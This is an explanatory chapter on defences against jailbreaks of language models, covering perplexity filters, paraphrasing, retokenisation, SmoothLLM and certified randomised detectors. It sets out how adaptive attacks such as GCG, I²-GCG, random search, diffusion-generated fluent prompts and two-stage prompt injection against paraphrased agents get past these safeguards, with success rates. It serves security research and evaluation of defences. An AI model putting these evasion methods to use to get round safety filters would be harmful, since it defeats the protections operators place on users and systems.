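Token search usually produces gibberish, and language models assign such text a very low probability. The first defence that Jain and colleagues tested was a perplexity filter, which uses this low probability to detect gibberish. The test is their main evidence that an attacker has too few degrees of freedom.

### What a perplexity filter measures

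Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text x of L tokens,

log PPL(x) = −(1/L) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A text whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05 has a perplexity of 6.7. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as an even choice among 6.7 tokens. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 have an average perplexity of at least 32,000 under any model.

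A plain filter applies one threshold to the whole text. A windowed filter divides the text into consecutive chunks of w tokens and rejects it if any chunk is too improbable:

plain: reject if −(1/L) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) > T, summing over the whole text

windowed: reject if −(1/w) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) > T′ for any chunk, summing over that chunk

The windows matter because an average over the whole text can hide a short stretch of high perplexity. Suppose someone pastes 300 tokens of a recipe, with a perplexity of 20, in front of 20 random tokens with a perplexity of 32,000. The whole text has a perplexity of about 32, which no practical filter would reject, but the chunks that cover the random tokens still have a perplexity of 32,000.

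In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used this trick against a plain filter. They trained three seven-billion-parameter models never to write the word "purple", so that nobody could dispute whether an attack had worked. The filter stopped every ordinary GCG suffix. Kim and colleagues then put a paragraph about a trip to the grocery store, repeated five times, in front of the prompt. Almost all the attack prompts now had a lower perplexity than any prompt without a suffix, and the attack succeeded 100%, 93.3% and 75.8% of the time on the three models.

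Finding the suffixes required white-box access to the models, but evading the filter did not require a joint search against both the models and the filter. Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped the attack. This is true of classifiers that evaluate the text as a whole, but a windowed filter would still have measured the suffix separately.

### The test of 2023

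Jain and colleagues tested a plain perplexity filter and a windowed one that used windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so both filters passed all of those requests when they had no suffix. They then added 20-token GCG suffixes, made without regard to the filter, and tried them on five chat models of six or seven billion parameters. The windowed filter caught every attack, while the plain filter missed 1% on one model and none on the others.

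Next they assumed an attacker who knows the filter completely and minimises a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − α) × L_target + α × L_ppl

L_target is the usual loss for the opening the attacker wants, L_ppl is the log-perplexity, and α sets the relative weight of the two. The attack was tested on 100 requests with values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the models complied about as often as they did with no suffix. With more weight on perplexity, attack success fell further.

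They also varied the length of the suffix, keeping α at 0.1. (They give the windowed pass rate for 20 tokens as 20% in one place and 17% in another.)

| Suffix length | Success against the model | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

Ten tokens did better than twenty on both counts. The lower pass rate for twenty is unsurprising, since a longer suffix covers more chunks and any one of them can trigger the filter. The lower success rate fits a weak search better than a shortage of freedom, because twenty tokens allow far more combinations than ten and the search had to spread the same number of trials over them. The 52% is also well above the bare requests' success rates of 5% on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco, another open model. So even in this test, an adaptive attacker who chose the right length had some success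 against the model.

The filters also flagged ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%, averaged over the five models. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues say that dropping one in ten ordinary requests is untenable. They suggest that an operator could instead pass suspicious prompts to other defences, or use the filter to help identify malicious users.

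According to Kim and colleagues, the test counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. That measure tends to overstate success, so it can't explain why the adaptive attack did so badly. The cause could be a weak optimiser or a real shortage of suffixes that fool both the model and the filter.

### How many strings a filter leaves

Part of the question about freedom is a matter of counting. A model's probability for a suffix of L tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a suffix with perplexity P has a probability of exactly P⁻ᴸ, and one with a lower perplexity has a higher probability. The probabilities of all possible L-token suffixes add up to 1. If N of them have a perplexity of P or less, then

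N × P⁻ᴸ ≤ 1, and therefore N ≤ Pᴸ

There are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of twenty tokens. A filter that caps perplexity at 1,000 lets through at most 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, of them, or about one in 10³⁰. Picking suffixes at random would almost never produce one that passes, so an attack has to guide its search towards suffixes with low perplexity.

The figure of 10⁶⁰ is an upper bound on the number of suffixes that pass the filter. A model that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens at every step would reach it, and a more confident model would leave fewer suffixes. The bound includes suffixes that don't make the model comply. If one in 10⁵⁰ did, there could still be ten billion working suffixes, but there would be none if fluent suffixes never succeeded. Neither the bound nor a failed search is enough to distinguish these cases. That would require an experiment that finds suffixes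 that both pass the filter and make the model comply.

An attacker can regain some freedom by using a longer suffix. Each extra token multiplies the ceiling by P, so at a cap of 1,000 a suffix of thirty tokens has the same ceiling, 10⁹⁰, as one of twenty tokens with no filter. Windows prevent the attacker from using predictable text to offset unpredictable text, but they don't lower the ceiling if each chunk has the same cap, because the ceilings of the chunks multiply.

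### The trouble with a weighted sum

Regardless of how many suffixes exist, the 2023 attack had a weakness in its weighted sum, which kept rewarding lower perplexity even when a suffix was already below the filter's threshold. The filter only accepts or rejects, so going further below the threshold gains the attacker nothing. Suppose an attacker who wants a limerick has found three suffixes, and the filter rejects any with a log-perplexity above 8.

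| Suffix | L_target | Chance of the wanted opening | Log-perplexity | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 61% | 9.0 | rejects |
| B | 1.0 | 37% | 7.5 | accepts |
| C | 2.0 | 14% | 3.0 | accepts |

The attacker should choose B, the best suffix that passes the filter. When α is below 0.2, the weighted sum is lowest for A, which the filter blocks. When α is above 0.2, the sum is lowest for C, which is more fluent than the filter requires and much less likely to work. No value of α selects B, so an attacker who tried every weight would wrongly conclude that success and fluency are incompatible.

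### Discarding what the filter rejects

A simple alternative is to discard every candidate that fails the filter and rank the rest by L_target alone. In the toy example, this rule picks B. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to five published attacks.

Their own filter uses counts of bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, instead of a neural network. The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. The filter estimates a token's probability by dividing the number of times it followed the previous token by the number of times the previous token appeared, with a small correction for pairs that never occurred. It moves a window of eight tokens along the text and rejects the text if the perplexity in any window exceeds 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary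 text meets. Checking a candidate only requires looking up numbers in a table, so the attacker can do it thousands of times.

Boreiko and colleagues changed only the shortlist in GCG, restricting it to tokens that leave the resulting text able to pass the filter. Their version of random search, which needs no gradients, keeps a swap only if it lowers the loss and the resulting text passes the filter. It also draws new tokens from the 100,000 most common bigrams, out of roughly a billion possible pairs.

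The experiment used 300 requests from HarmBench and ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, all given a system prompt that stresses safety. A classifier made for HarmBench judged each reply in full. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 2,000 replies by hand. The classifier agreed with them 92% of the time, and most of its mistakes were successful attacks that it missed. The table gives average success rates, including those of three attacks whose design already favours readable text.

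| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST, which builds a suffix from likely next tokens | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter stopped almost every unadapted suffix from GCG and random search, as the filters of 2023 had. Adapting the attacks restored most of their success, and random search still did far better against the filter than any attack designed to produce readable text. Random search kept its carefully written prompt here, unlike in *Claudini*, so both the prompt and the search contributed to its lead over GCG.

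The filter's effect varied widely between models. On Llama-3.1-8B it barely affected random search (97% success before, 96% after), while on Llama-2-7B it reduced success from 82% to 63%. Before adaptation, the suffixes for Llama-2-7B relied heavily on token pairs that never occurred in the trillion-token collection, but the adapted suffixes rarely used such pairs.

Boreiko and colleagues say that Jain and colleagues created a false sense of security by reporting low success rates even for Vicuna, a model with little safety training. Boreiko's group also ran random search against the 2023 windowed filter, using Llama-2-7B and 50 requests, with the threshold set to pass 99.9% of ordinary instructions. Success fell from 90% to 62%, the same drop as with the bigram filter on those requests. The median attack took about one and a half times as much computation with the bigram filter as with no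 filter, and about seven times as much with the windowed filter, because the attacker had to run a language model to check each candidate.

They regard the extra computation an attacker needs as obscurity mistaken for robustness. Jain and colleagues would count it as protection, since they proposed judging a defence by how much computation it forces on the attacker, but a sevenfold increase is small on either view.

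The median perplexity of the adapted suffixes' eight-token windows, measured with Llama-2-7B, fell from about 784,000 to about 56,000, which is still far above that of ordinary writing. The suffixes pass the filter because its threshold is loose. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened it so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, random search struggled to exceed a 25% attack success rate on Llama-2-7B.

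A tighter threshold is worse for users, both in English and in other languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated their test requests into twelve languages and ran them through the generous version of the filter. It flagged 0.3% of the English originals, none of the Chinese or Korean translations, 29% of the German, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. Rejecting these requests did no damage because they were harmful, but the filter was reacting to the language and would presumably treat harmless Finnish requests the same way.

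### Optimising the whole system

An attacker can also treat the model and filter as one system that turns an input into an output. A candidate that the filter blocks then counts as a failure, even if it would have worked on the model alone. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built an attack called I²-GCG on this principle in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. For a filter that only accepts or rejects, this should have nearly the same effect as discarding blocked candidates, but the principle also applies to defences that change the prompt and give no verdict.

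The main test used Llama-3-8B with a plain perplexity filter, 50 requests from AdvBench and a suffix budget of twenty tokens. At each step the program makes 512 candidates by changing one token at a time, scores each by the loss for the wanted opening, and keeps the best. With up to 500 steps, the attack succeeded on an average of 99.3% of the requests across three runs with different random seeds (98%, 100% and 100%).

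The 2023 test also used twenty tokens as its standard length, but attackers there could pass the plain filter only by giving up most of their success against the model. Twenty tokens can evidently be enough to fool both the model and the filter. The models and thresholds differed between the tests, but the main change was in the attack. To find out which parts of the attack mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time, stopping every run at 100 steps to save computing time.

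| Version, 100 steps | Average success | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 88.0% | 86–90% |
| Optimises the model alone, ignoring the filter | 8.0% | 0–22% |
| Tokens may differ between search and use | 9.3% | 4–16% |
| Starts from the same suffix for every request | 36.0% | 30–46% |
| Uses gradients to choose candidates | 42.7% | 4–82% |

Ignoring the filter ruined the attack, which confirms that the filter stops an attacker who doesn't plan for it. Careless handling of tokens did nearly as much damage, because even a stray space between the request and the suffix can change how the text is split into tokens. An evaluation with this bug would make almost any defence look strong. Starting from the previous request's suffix also helped a great deal, so a suffix found for one request is partly reusable for the next.

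Surprisingly, using gradients halved the success rate here, although gradient-based methods usually search better than blind substitution when there is no defence. Chen and colleagues explain that many defences contain steps with no usable gradient, so candidates chosen by gradient are unreliable. A filter adds a more specific problem, because a gradient computed only from the language model's loss will tend to fill the shortlist with tokens that the filter rejects. Boreiko and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since GCG lost only four percentage points when its shortlist excluded such tokens.

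The size of the effect is uncertain. The three runs with gradients succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of requests, so a few more seeds could change the average substantially. These runs are too few to conclude that gradients are harmful in general. However, the complete attack did not need gradients, which matters for gray-box security because an operator who hides the model's parameters removes only the attacker's access to gradients.

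An attacker without gradients must still obtain the loss for a chosen opening from the complete defended system. The 100-step version of the attack needs this loss for 51,200 candidates per request, and the full version needs it for up to five times as many. The attacker must also know exactly how the system divides its input into tokens. Someone who gets back only text, or only a refusal, has neither the loss nor any direct substitute for it. In a gray-box setting, the remaining protection against this attack therefore comes from limiting the feedback and the number of queries.

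Chen and colleagues ran the full attack on three other defences that always treat the same input the same way. One shows the model examples of refusals before the request, another reminds it to behave responsibly, and the third, PAT, adds protective text tuned against attacks. With these defences, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B still refused 0% of requests in every case except one, where the figure was 2%. Defences that randomise the input did much better in the same test, though Chen and colleagues doubt that those figures reflect real robustness.

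All these figures come from a lenient judge, which counted a reply as a successful attack if it contained none of ten refusal phrases. The 99.3% is therefore better evidence that the attack got past the filter and suppressed the refusal than that the replies were harmful. The comparisons between versions are more reliable because the same judge scored them all.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who did not know about the defence, by optimising suffixes on the undefended model and then submitting them through the perplexity filter. Suffixes from I²-GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with Vicuna, 30% with Llama-2 and none with Llama-3. But suffixes from MAC, a variant of GCG, succeeded on 76% with Vicuna and 54% with Llama-2. Gibberish from an unaware attacker is therefore not always improbable enough for the filter to catch.

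### Fluent prompts

The attacks described so far start from gibberish and force it under a limit. Another approach is to search only through plausible text. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidates from a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. Most language models write from left to right and so can't easily suggest a new word for the middle of a sentence.

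Their program writes a complete 80-token prompt rather than a suffix, starting from 80 blanks. At each step it picks a quarter of the positions, uses the diffusion model to find the 32 most likely tokens for each, and tests a random tenth of these proposals, 64 in all. The target model can't process blanks, so the diffusion model first fills any that remain with a quick draft. The target then scores the completed text, and the program keeps the best new token but discards the draft. Without the drafts, the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 85% to 65%.

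The score is a weighted sum of the loss for the wanted opening and the perplexity of the prompt, as in 2023, with two changes. The program rescales both terms to run from 0 to 1 over the current candidates before adding them, so that neither dominates just because its numbers are larger. When it later collects successful prompts to choose from, it discards those whose perplexity exceeds the filter's threshold.

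The attack needs log-probabilities from the target model but no gradients, which Turbal and colleagues call a gray-box setting. Their filter measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, with a threshold that one in ten ordinary user messages would exceed. They tested the attack on 48 requests from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the replies.

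| Target model | Success, with and without the filter | Average perplexity of the prompts | Filter's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.4% | 78 | 378 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.9% | 105 | 536 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 44 | 245 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70.8% | 66 | 304 |

The filter did not change any of these rates. But fluent proposals alone were not enough. When Turbal and colleagues removed the perplexity term on Llama-3-8B, average perplexity rose to 949 and success through the filter fell to 16.7%. A search that optimises only for the wanted reply drifts towards strange text, even when each proposal is plausible in its context.

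The weighted sum that failed in 2023 worked in 2026, at least against a plain filter. By then the proposals were better, the two terms were on the same scale, and the attacker controlled 80 tokens instead of 20. At a perplexity of 378, the counting bound for 80 tokens is about 10²⁰⁶, far more than the number of unrestricted 20-token suffixes. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes, but together they were enough to remove the conflict that Jain and colleagues observed.

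A prompt written from scratch might succeed by asking for something milder than the original request. To check for this, Turbal and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a model that grades how completely a reply fulfils a harmful request. The average grade on Llama-3-8B was 0.72 out of 1, so most replies were substantial. The reported success rates are for the best prompt from a pool, which another language model selected after reading the replies. Choosing at random among the highest-scoring prompts instead gave the same success rate, 85.4%.

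The comparison with older attacks is less fair. GCG scored 0% on Llama-3-8B in this study, but the researchers had compressed the model's parameters to save memory and limited each attack to an hour. GCG reached 25% on the uncompressed model. The researchers did not test commercial models, or whether prompts made for one model work on another. The same method also got past Llama Guard when a term for a trained detector was added, though the attacker could read the detector's scores in that test.

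### How much depends on the filter

These studies disagree partly because their filters differed greatly in strictness. The table lists the strictest tests for which the filter's rejection rate on ordinary text is known.

| Test | What the filter examines | Ordinary text rejected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, ten-token suffix | windows of ten tokens | about 9% | at most 32% |
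| Boreiko and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | windows of eight tokens | 0.1% | 62% |
| Boreiko and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | windows of eight tokens | 5% | rarely above 25% |
| Turbal and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | whole prompt | 10% | 85% |

Chen and colleagues' figure of 99.3% is omitted here because they used the filter's original settings, which were probably lenient. Ordinary GCG suffixes, made without regard to the filter, got past it and succeeded on 28% of requests with Vicuna, whereas the 2023 filters caught all such suffixes on the same family of models.

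Plain filters fail even when they are strict enough to block one legitimate user in ten. Strict windowed filters have done better, and they may leave an attacker little freedom to fool the model and filter together, since every stretch of eight or ten tokens has to look ordinary. But the attacks they withstood started from gibberish. Turbal and colleagues report no test of windowed filters, which would presumably reduce the success of prompts that are fluent throughout much less than they reduced that of random search.

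Fluent prompts also reduce the value of keeping the filter secret. An attacker who pushes gibberish just under the threshold has to know the threshold, and lowering it slightly would block the attack. The prompts for Llama-3-8B had an average perplexity of 78 against a threshold of 378, so most of them would probably pass a filter several times stricter. The current threshold already rejects a tenth of ordinary messages, and lowering it that far would reject many more.

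## Defences that rewrite or randomise the input

A strict filter rejects messages from legitimate users. Other defences let every message through but first paraphrase it, divide it into different tokens, or alter it at random. These changes are meant to disrupt an optimised suffix, which usually depends on its exact tokens, while preserving the meaning of an ordinary request. They therefore work better against attacks that rely on exact wording than against those that rely on meaning.

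### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt before passing it to an open model. They tested harmful requests with GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, and also tried the same prompts on Alpaca.

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Request without a suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

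On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate to roughly that of the harmful request without the suffix. Alpaca complies with nearly every harmful request anyway, so removing the suffix hardly helped. The success rate on Alpaca fell slightly below that of the request alone because ChatGPT, the paraphraser, sometimes detected a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase. An attack therefore has to get past the paraphraser's safety training as well as the target's.

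Paraphrasing also made answers to harmless instructions worse, lowering AlpacaEval scores by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. One cause was that ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the messages that a detector flags, so that a false alarm would lower the quality of a reply but not block it.

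### Known and hidden paraphrasers

An attacker who knows the paraphraser can first find a text that jailbreaks the target model, then search for an input that makes the paraphraser output that text. To check that the second step is possible, Jain and colleagues ran GCG on a Llama-2-7B paraphraser and got it to output all ten tokens of a string they had chosen. They concluded that existing optimisers seemed able to beat this defence, but not the perplexity filter, when the attacker has the defence's parameters. But this was one demonstration, and they reported no success rate for the complete attack.

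Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested an attack on agents defended by a paraphraser. The agents read material such as emails and reviews, in which an attacker had planted an instruction to misuse a tool. The attack placed one optimised string before the instruction to make the agent obey it, and another after it to make the paraphraser copy the first string and the instruction word for word. The researchers used 100 test cases and counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the attacker's tools, which is less open to dispute than judging whether a reply is harmful.

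| Agent | Instruction alone, no defence | String made without regard to paraphrasing, paraphrased | Two-stage attack, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% | 8% | 54% |

The unadapted strings succeeded about as often as the bare instruction, as in 2023. The bare instruction was already effective against Vicuna, so cancelling the string gave little protection. The two-stage attack succeeded much more often than the bare instruction.

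Each agent's own model also served as its paraphraser, and the attacker had all the parameters and prompts. A hidden paraphraser is harder to attack because the attacker has no gradient or loss for it and sees only the target's final reply. A refusal could mean that the paraphraser garbled the attack string or that the target resisted it. The string is also fragile, so a copy with a few wrong words may not work. In the 2023 test, ChatGPT also chose its words partly at random, so the same input could produce different paraphrases.

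The attacker could optimise the string on a surrogate paraphraser and hope that it transfers to the hidden one. Jain and colleagues left that experiment to future work, and Zhan and colleagues say they did not study gray-box attacks, so the case for hiding the paraphraser was plausible but untested in both papers.

### Retokenisation

A milder defence leaves the text alone and changes how the system divides it into tokens. Many tokenisers start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge pairs that are common in written text, so "limerick" might become "lim", "er" and "ick". BPE-dropout skips some of these merges at random, which produces more, shorter tokens. Models handle ordinary text fairly well in this form, perhaps because their training data contain many misspellings and broken words, but a GCG suffix may lose the particular tokens that made it work.

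Jain and colleagues got the best results on Vicuna and Guanaco by skipping 40% of the merges.

| Model | Attack, normal tokens | Attack, 40% of merges skipped | Bare request, normal tokens | Bare request, 40% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The defence was much weaker than paraphrasing, and it also weakened refusals. Vicuna complied with 11% of harmful requests with no attack added, up from 6%, and compliance generally rose as the system skipped more merges. Jain and colleagues checked that the replies were coherent, and concluded that the models had learnt to refuse requests split into the usual tokens but not into unusual ones. They suggest using BPE-dropout during safety training. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54% to 48%, and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%.

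Another test used an adaptive attack made only of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves the defence nothing to split. Against the defence, this attack succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna and 50% on Guanaco, no better than the original suffixes. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the spaced suffixes were poor attacks even without it. With normal tokenisation, they succeeded only 7% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 79% for ordinary suffixes.

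### Random changes and a vote

Changing a few characters at random also breaks many suffixes. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that altering a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix usually cut its success by at least half, and often by more than a factor of ten. They based a defence on this fragility:

1. The system makes several copies of the message and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, at random positions.
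2. The model answers every copy, and a judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases or another model, decides whether each reply is a jailbreak.
3. If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the other replies.

Suppose that a suffix works on a single altered copy with probability s, independently of the other copies. With seven copies the attacker needs at least four successes, so

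P(attack succeeds) = Σ C(7, t) × sᵗ × (1 − s)⁷⁻ᵗ, summing over t = 4, 5, 6 and 7

| Chance of surviving on one copy | Chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 87% |
| 90% | 99.7% |

Voting makes an attack less likely to succeed if its suffix usually fails on an altered copy, but more likely to succeed if the suffix usually works. A stricter rule would return a jailbroken reply only if all seven copies produced one. A suffix that works on each copy 70% of the time would then succeed about 8% of the time. But if the judge only checks for refusals, this rule would also refuse a harmless request whenever the model refused even one copy.

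The random changes are new for each message, so an attacker can also try again. At 13% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 74%. Retrying helps a user attempting a jailbreak more than someone who plants an instruction in an email that the assistant reads once.

Robey and colleagues derive a formula for the defence's success by assuming that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, and always works otherwise. In their example, a prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If the system changes 10% of the characters, or sixteen, about nine of the changes fall in the suffix, so a suffix that can't tolerate five changes would almost always fail. They call this result a certificate, but it only covers suffixes that are fragile in this way, and an attacker can look for one that isn't.

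#### Results and costs

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. Robey and colleagues reduced both rates to below 1% by using more than six copies of the prompt with some characters replaced. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters replaced, reduced Vicuna's rate to 13.9%. The defence was less effective against PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary prose. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

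Altering characters also makes the models less accurate on ordinary questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters and using twenty copies lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2. The model must also reply to each copy. Robey and colleagues compare this favourably with the roughly 256,000 queries that GCG uses to make a suffix, but the operator has to run the extra copies for every message, while an attacker may be able to reuse a suffix after making it once.

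They also ran an adaptive attack, which did no better than suffixes made for an undefended model. GCG needs gradients, and random character changes provide none, so they built a substitute defence that smooths over tokens instead and has usable gradients. They optimised suffixes against this substitute and tested them on the real defence. Those suffixes may have failed because the real defence is strong, or because the substitute was too different from it.

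Later versions change the kind of noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses rewrites that preserve meaning instead of random character changes, which combines paraphrasing with a vote. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to the embeddings and leaves the text unchanged.

### How randomness slows the search

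Randomness can defeat an attack in two ways. The attacker may need a suffix that still works after many different random changes, and few or no such suffixes may exist. Randomness also makes the loss vary from one measurement to the next, so a search program can miss suffixes that would work. Only the first effect makes the system more robust, because a more careful search can overcome the second.

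The noise affects even a white-box attacker, who knows how the defence works but can't predict its next random changes. Suppose that two suffixes have average losses of 1.0 and 1.1, and that each measurement varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the program measures each suffix once, it picks the better one only 56% of the time, assuming normally distributed noise. The remedy is to average k independent measurements:

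standard deviation of the average = σ / √k

With 100 measurements per suffix, the standard deviation falls tenfold to 0.05, and the program picks the better suffix 92% of the time. But a standard GCG run would need 25.6 million evaluations instead of 256,000.

A program that compares 512 candidates at once also tends to pick the one with the luckiest measurement. Even if all the candidates were equally good, the lowest of 512 single measurements would be about 1.5 below their true loss, so the program would record a large improvement when nothing had improved. Averaging 100 measurements of each candidate reduces this false improvement to about 0.15.

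An attacker who runs a private copy of the system can save some of this work by applying the same random changes to every candidate, which cancels part of the noise when the program compares them. The final suffix must still work under new changes, so the program has to use enough different ones to avoid finding a suffix that works only under a few. An attacker who goes through a defended service can't reuse changes in this way, because the operator makes the random choices. An attacker who needs complete replies from the defence also has to wait for the model to answer every copy of the prompt. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) used SmoothLLM with six copies, so each candidate required six replies from the target model.

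Carlini and Wagner overcame the same obstacle for images with a loss that covered many random versions of the classifier. Their success suggests that a failed attack does not prove a randomised defence is secure, although each measurement takes far less computation on an image classifier than on a language model.

### A strong attack that mostly failed

Chen and colleagues tested three randomised defences against I²-GCG, the attack that almost eliminated refusals when the defences were filters and protective prompts. One of the three was SmoothLLM, and the other two alter each token with 25% probability, either by replacing it with a random token or by masking it, and then use a diffusion language model to repair the text. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that the model still refused when the attacker had white-box access and a 20-token suffix.

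| Model | Random replacement | Masking | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 80% | 64% |

Adapting the attack to the two token-based defences helped surprisingly little. The defended models had refusal rates of 86% to 100% against I²-GCG suffixes made for the undefended models. Optimising against the complete system lowered those rates by at most 20 percentage points.

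Chen and colleagues regard these figures as loose upper bounds on the defences' robustness, because randomness can make successful attacks harder to find without removing them, as it did for images. They also argue that twenty tokens are enough to change what a request means. For instance, a suffix asking the model to refuse and explain the danger could make a harmful request harmless, and a detector would then be right to call it safe. If a defended detector keeps its verdict in over 60% of such tests, some of its apparent robustness must therefore come from a weak search.

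The argument about meaning applies better to detectors than to the table's figures, which count the chat model's refusals. A suffix that asks for a refusal might change a detector's verdict, but it wouldn't produce a jailbreak. The general warning about noise still holds, and the true refusal rates could be much lower than 62% to 88%, but the experiment doesn't show how much lower. Even the paper's best optimised suffixes got past these defences on at most 38% of requests.

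Random replacement and masking made Vicuna more vulnerable to one ordinary-language attack, ICA, which puts examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the real request. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts without a defence, but only 16% with random replacement and 30% with masking. The repaired text evidently kept enough of the examples for the attack to work but lost something that had triggered refusals.

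### Certificates for randomised detectors

Since failed attacks can't establish that a defence is secure, Chen and colleagues also calculated how much change certain randomised detectors can provably withstand. A detector gives each noisy text z a score f(z) between 0 and 1, where 1 means harmful. The smoothed function is the average score over all the noisy versions of a prompt x:

g(x) = Σ p(z | x) × f(z), summing over all noisy texts z

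The system raises an alarm if the average g(x) is at least a threshold τ. Certifying a harmful prompt means proving that g(x) stays at or above τ whichever d tokens the attacker changes. The certified radius is the largest d for which this can be proved.

#### The worst case as a knapsack problem

Because nobody can check the detector on every possible noisy text, Chen and colleagues estimate only its average score p for the original prompt, then assume the worst detector consistent with that average. That detector gives its high scores to noisy texts that often arise from the original prompt but rarely from the altered one.

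Finding the worst detector is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to fill a bag of fixed capacity. Each noisy text is an item. Its weight is the probability that the original prompt produces it, and its value is the probability that the altered prompt does. The chosen items must have a total weight of exactly p and the lowest possible total value, which is the lowest average score the altered prompt could receive. If items can be split, the solution is to take them in increasing order of value divided by weight.

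Masking gives an especially simple answer. Suppose that noise masks each token with probability β and that the attacker has changed d tokens. If any changed position remains unmasked, the noisy text contains a token from the original prompt that the altered prompt could never have produced there. Such texts have no value and a combined weight of 1 − βᵈ, so the solver takes them first. If the noise masks all d positions, both prompts produce the text with the same probability. Therefore

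g(altered prompt) ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ)

For example, with β = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the average score is at least 0.15 after two changes and 0.025 after three. After four, the formula guarantees nothing. A system that raises the alarm at 0.1 would have a certified radius of two tokens.

If p is all we know about the detector's behaviour, no method can give a stronger certificate.

#### Radii of 2.02 and 6.41

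The calculation for random replacement is longer but uses the same principle. For a detector based on GPT-4o, it gave an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens over 50 harmful requests, where the radius is the number of replaced tokens, anywhere in the prompt, that the proof covers.

The other figure, 6.41 tokens, is for a detector based on Llama-3-8B in a setting meant to resemble suffix attacks. Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed and appended twenty repetitions of a padding string. They applied noise to everything after the fixed part, since a defender doesn't know where an attacker's suffix begins. The radius is the number of replaced tokens within that region, not the length of a suffix the attacker may append. SmoothLLM's certificates are measured in characters, so its radius of 5.26 in this setting may amount to a single word.

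A standard suffix of twenty tokens is far outside these limits, so the certificate doesn't show whether such a suffix would work. A better detector wouldn't help much. With 25% masking, the guaranteed score after twenty changes can't exceed 0.25²⁰, about one in a trillion. Given the threshold and number of samples in the experiment, the formula can't certify more than seven changes even if the detector flags every noisy copy.

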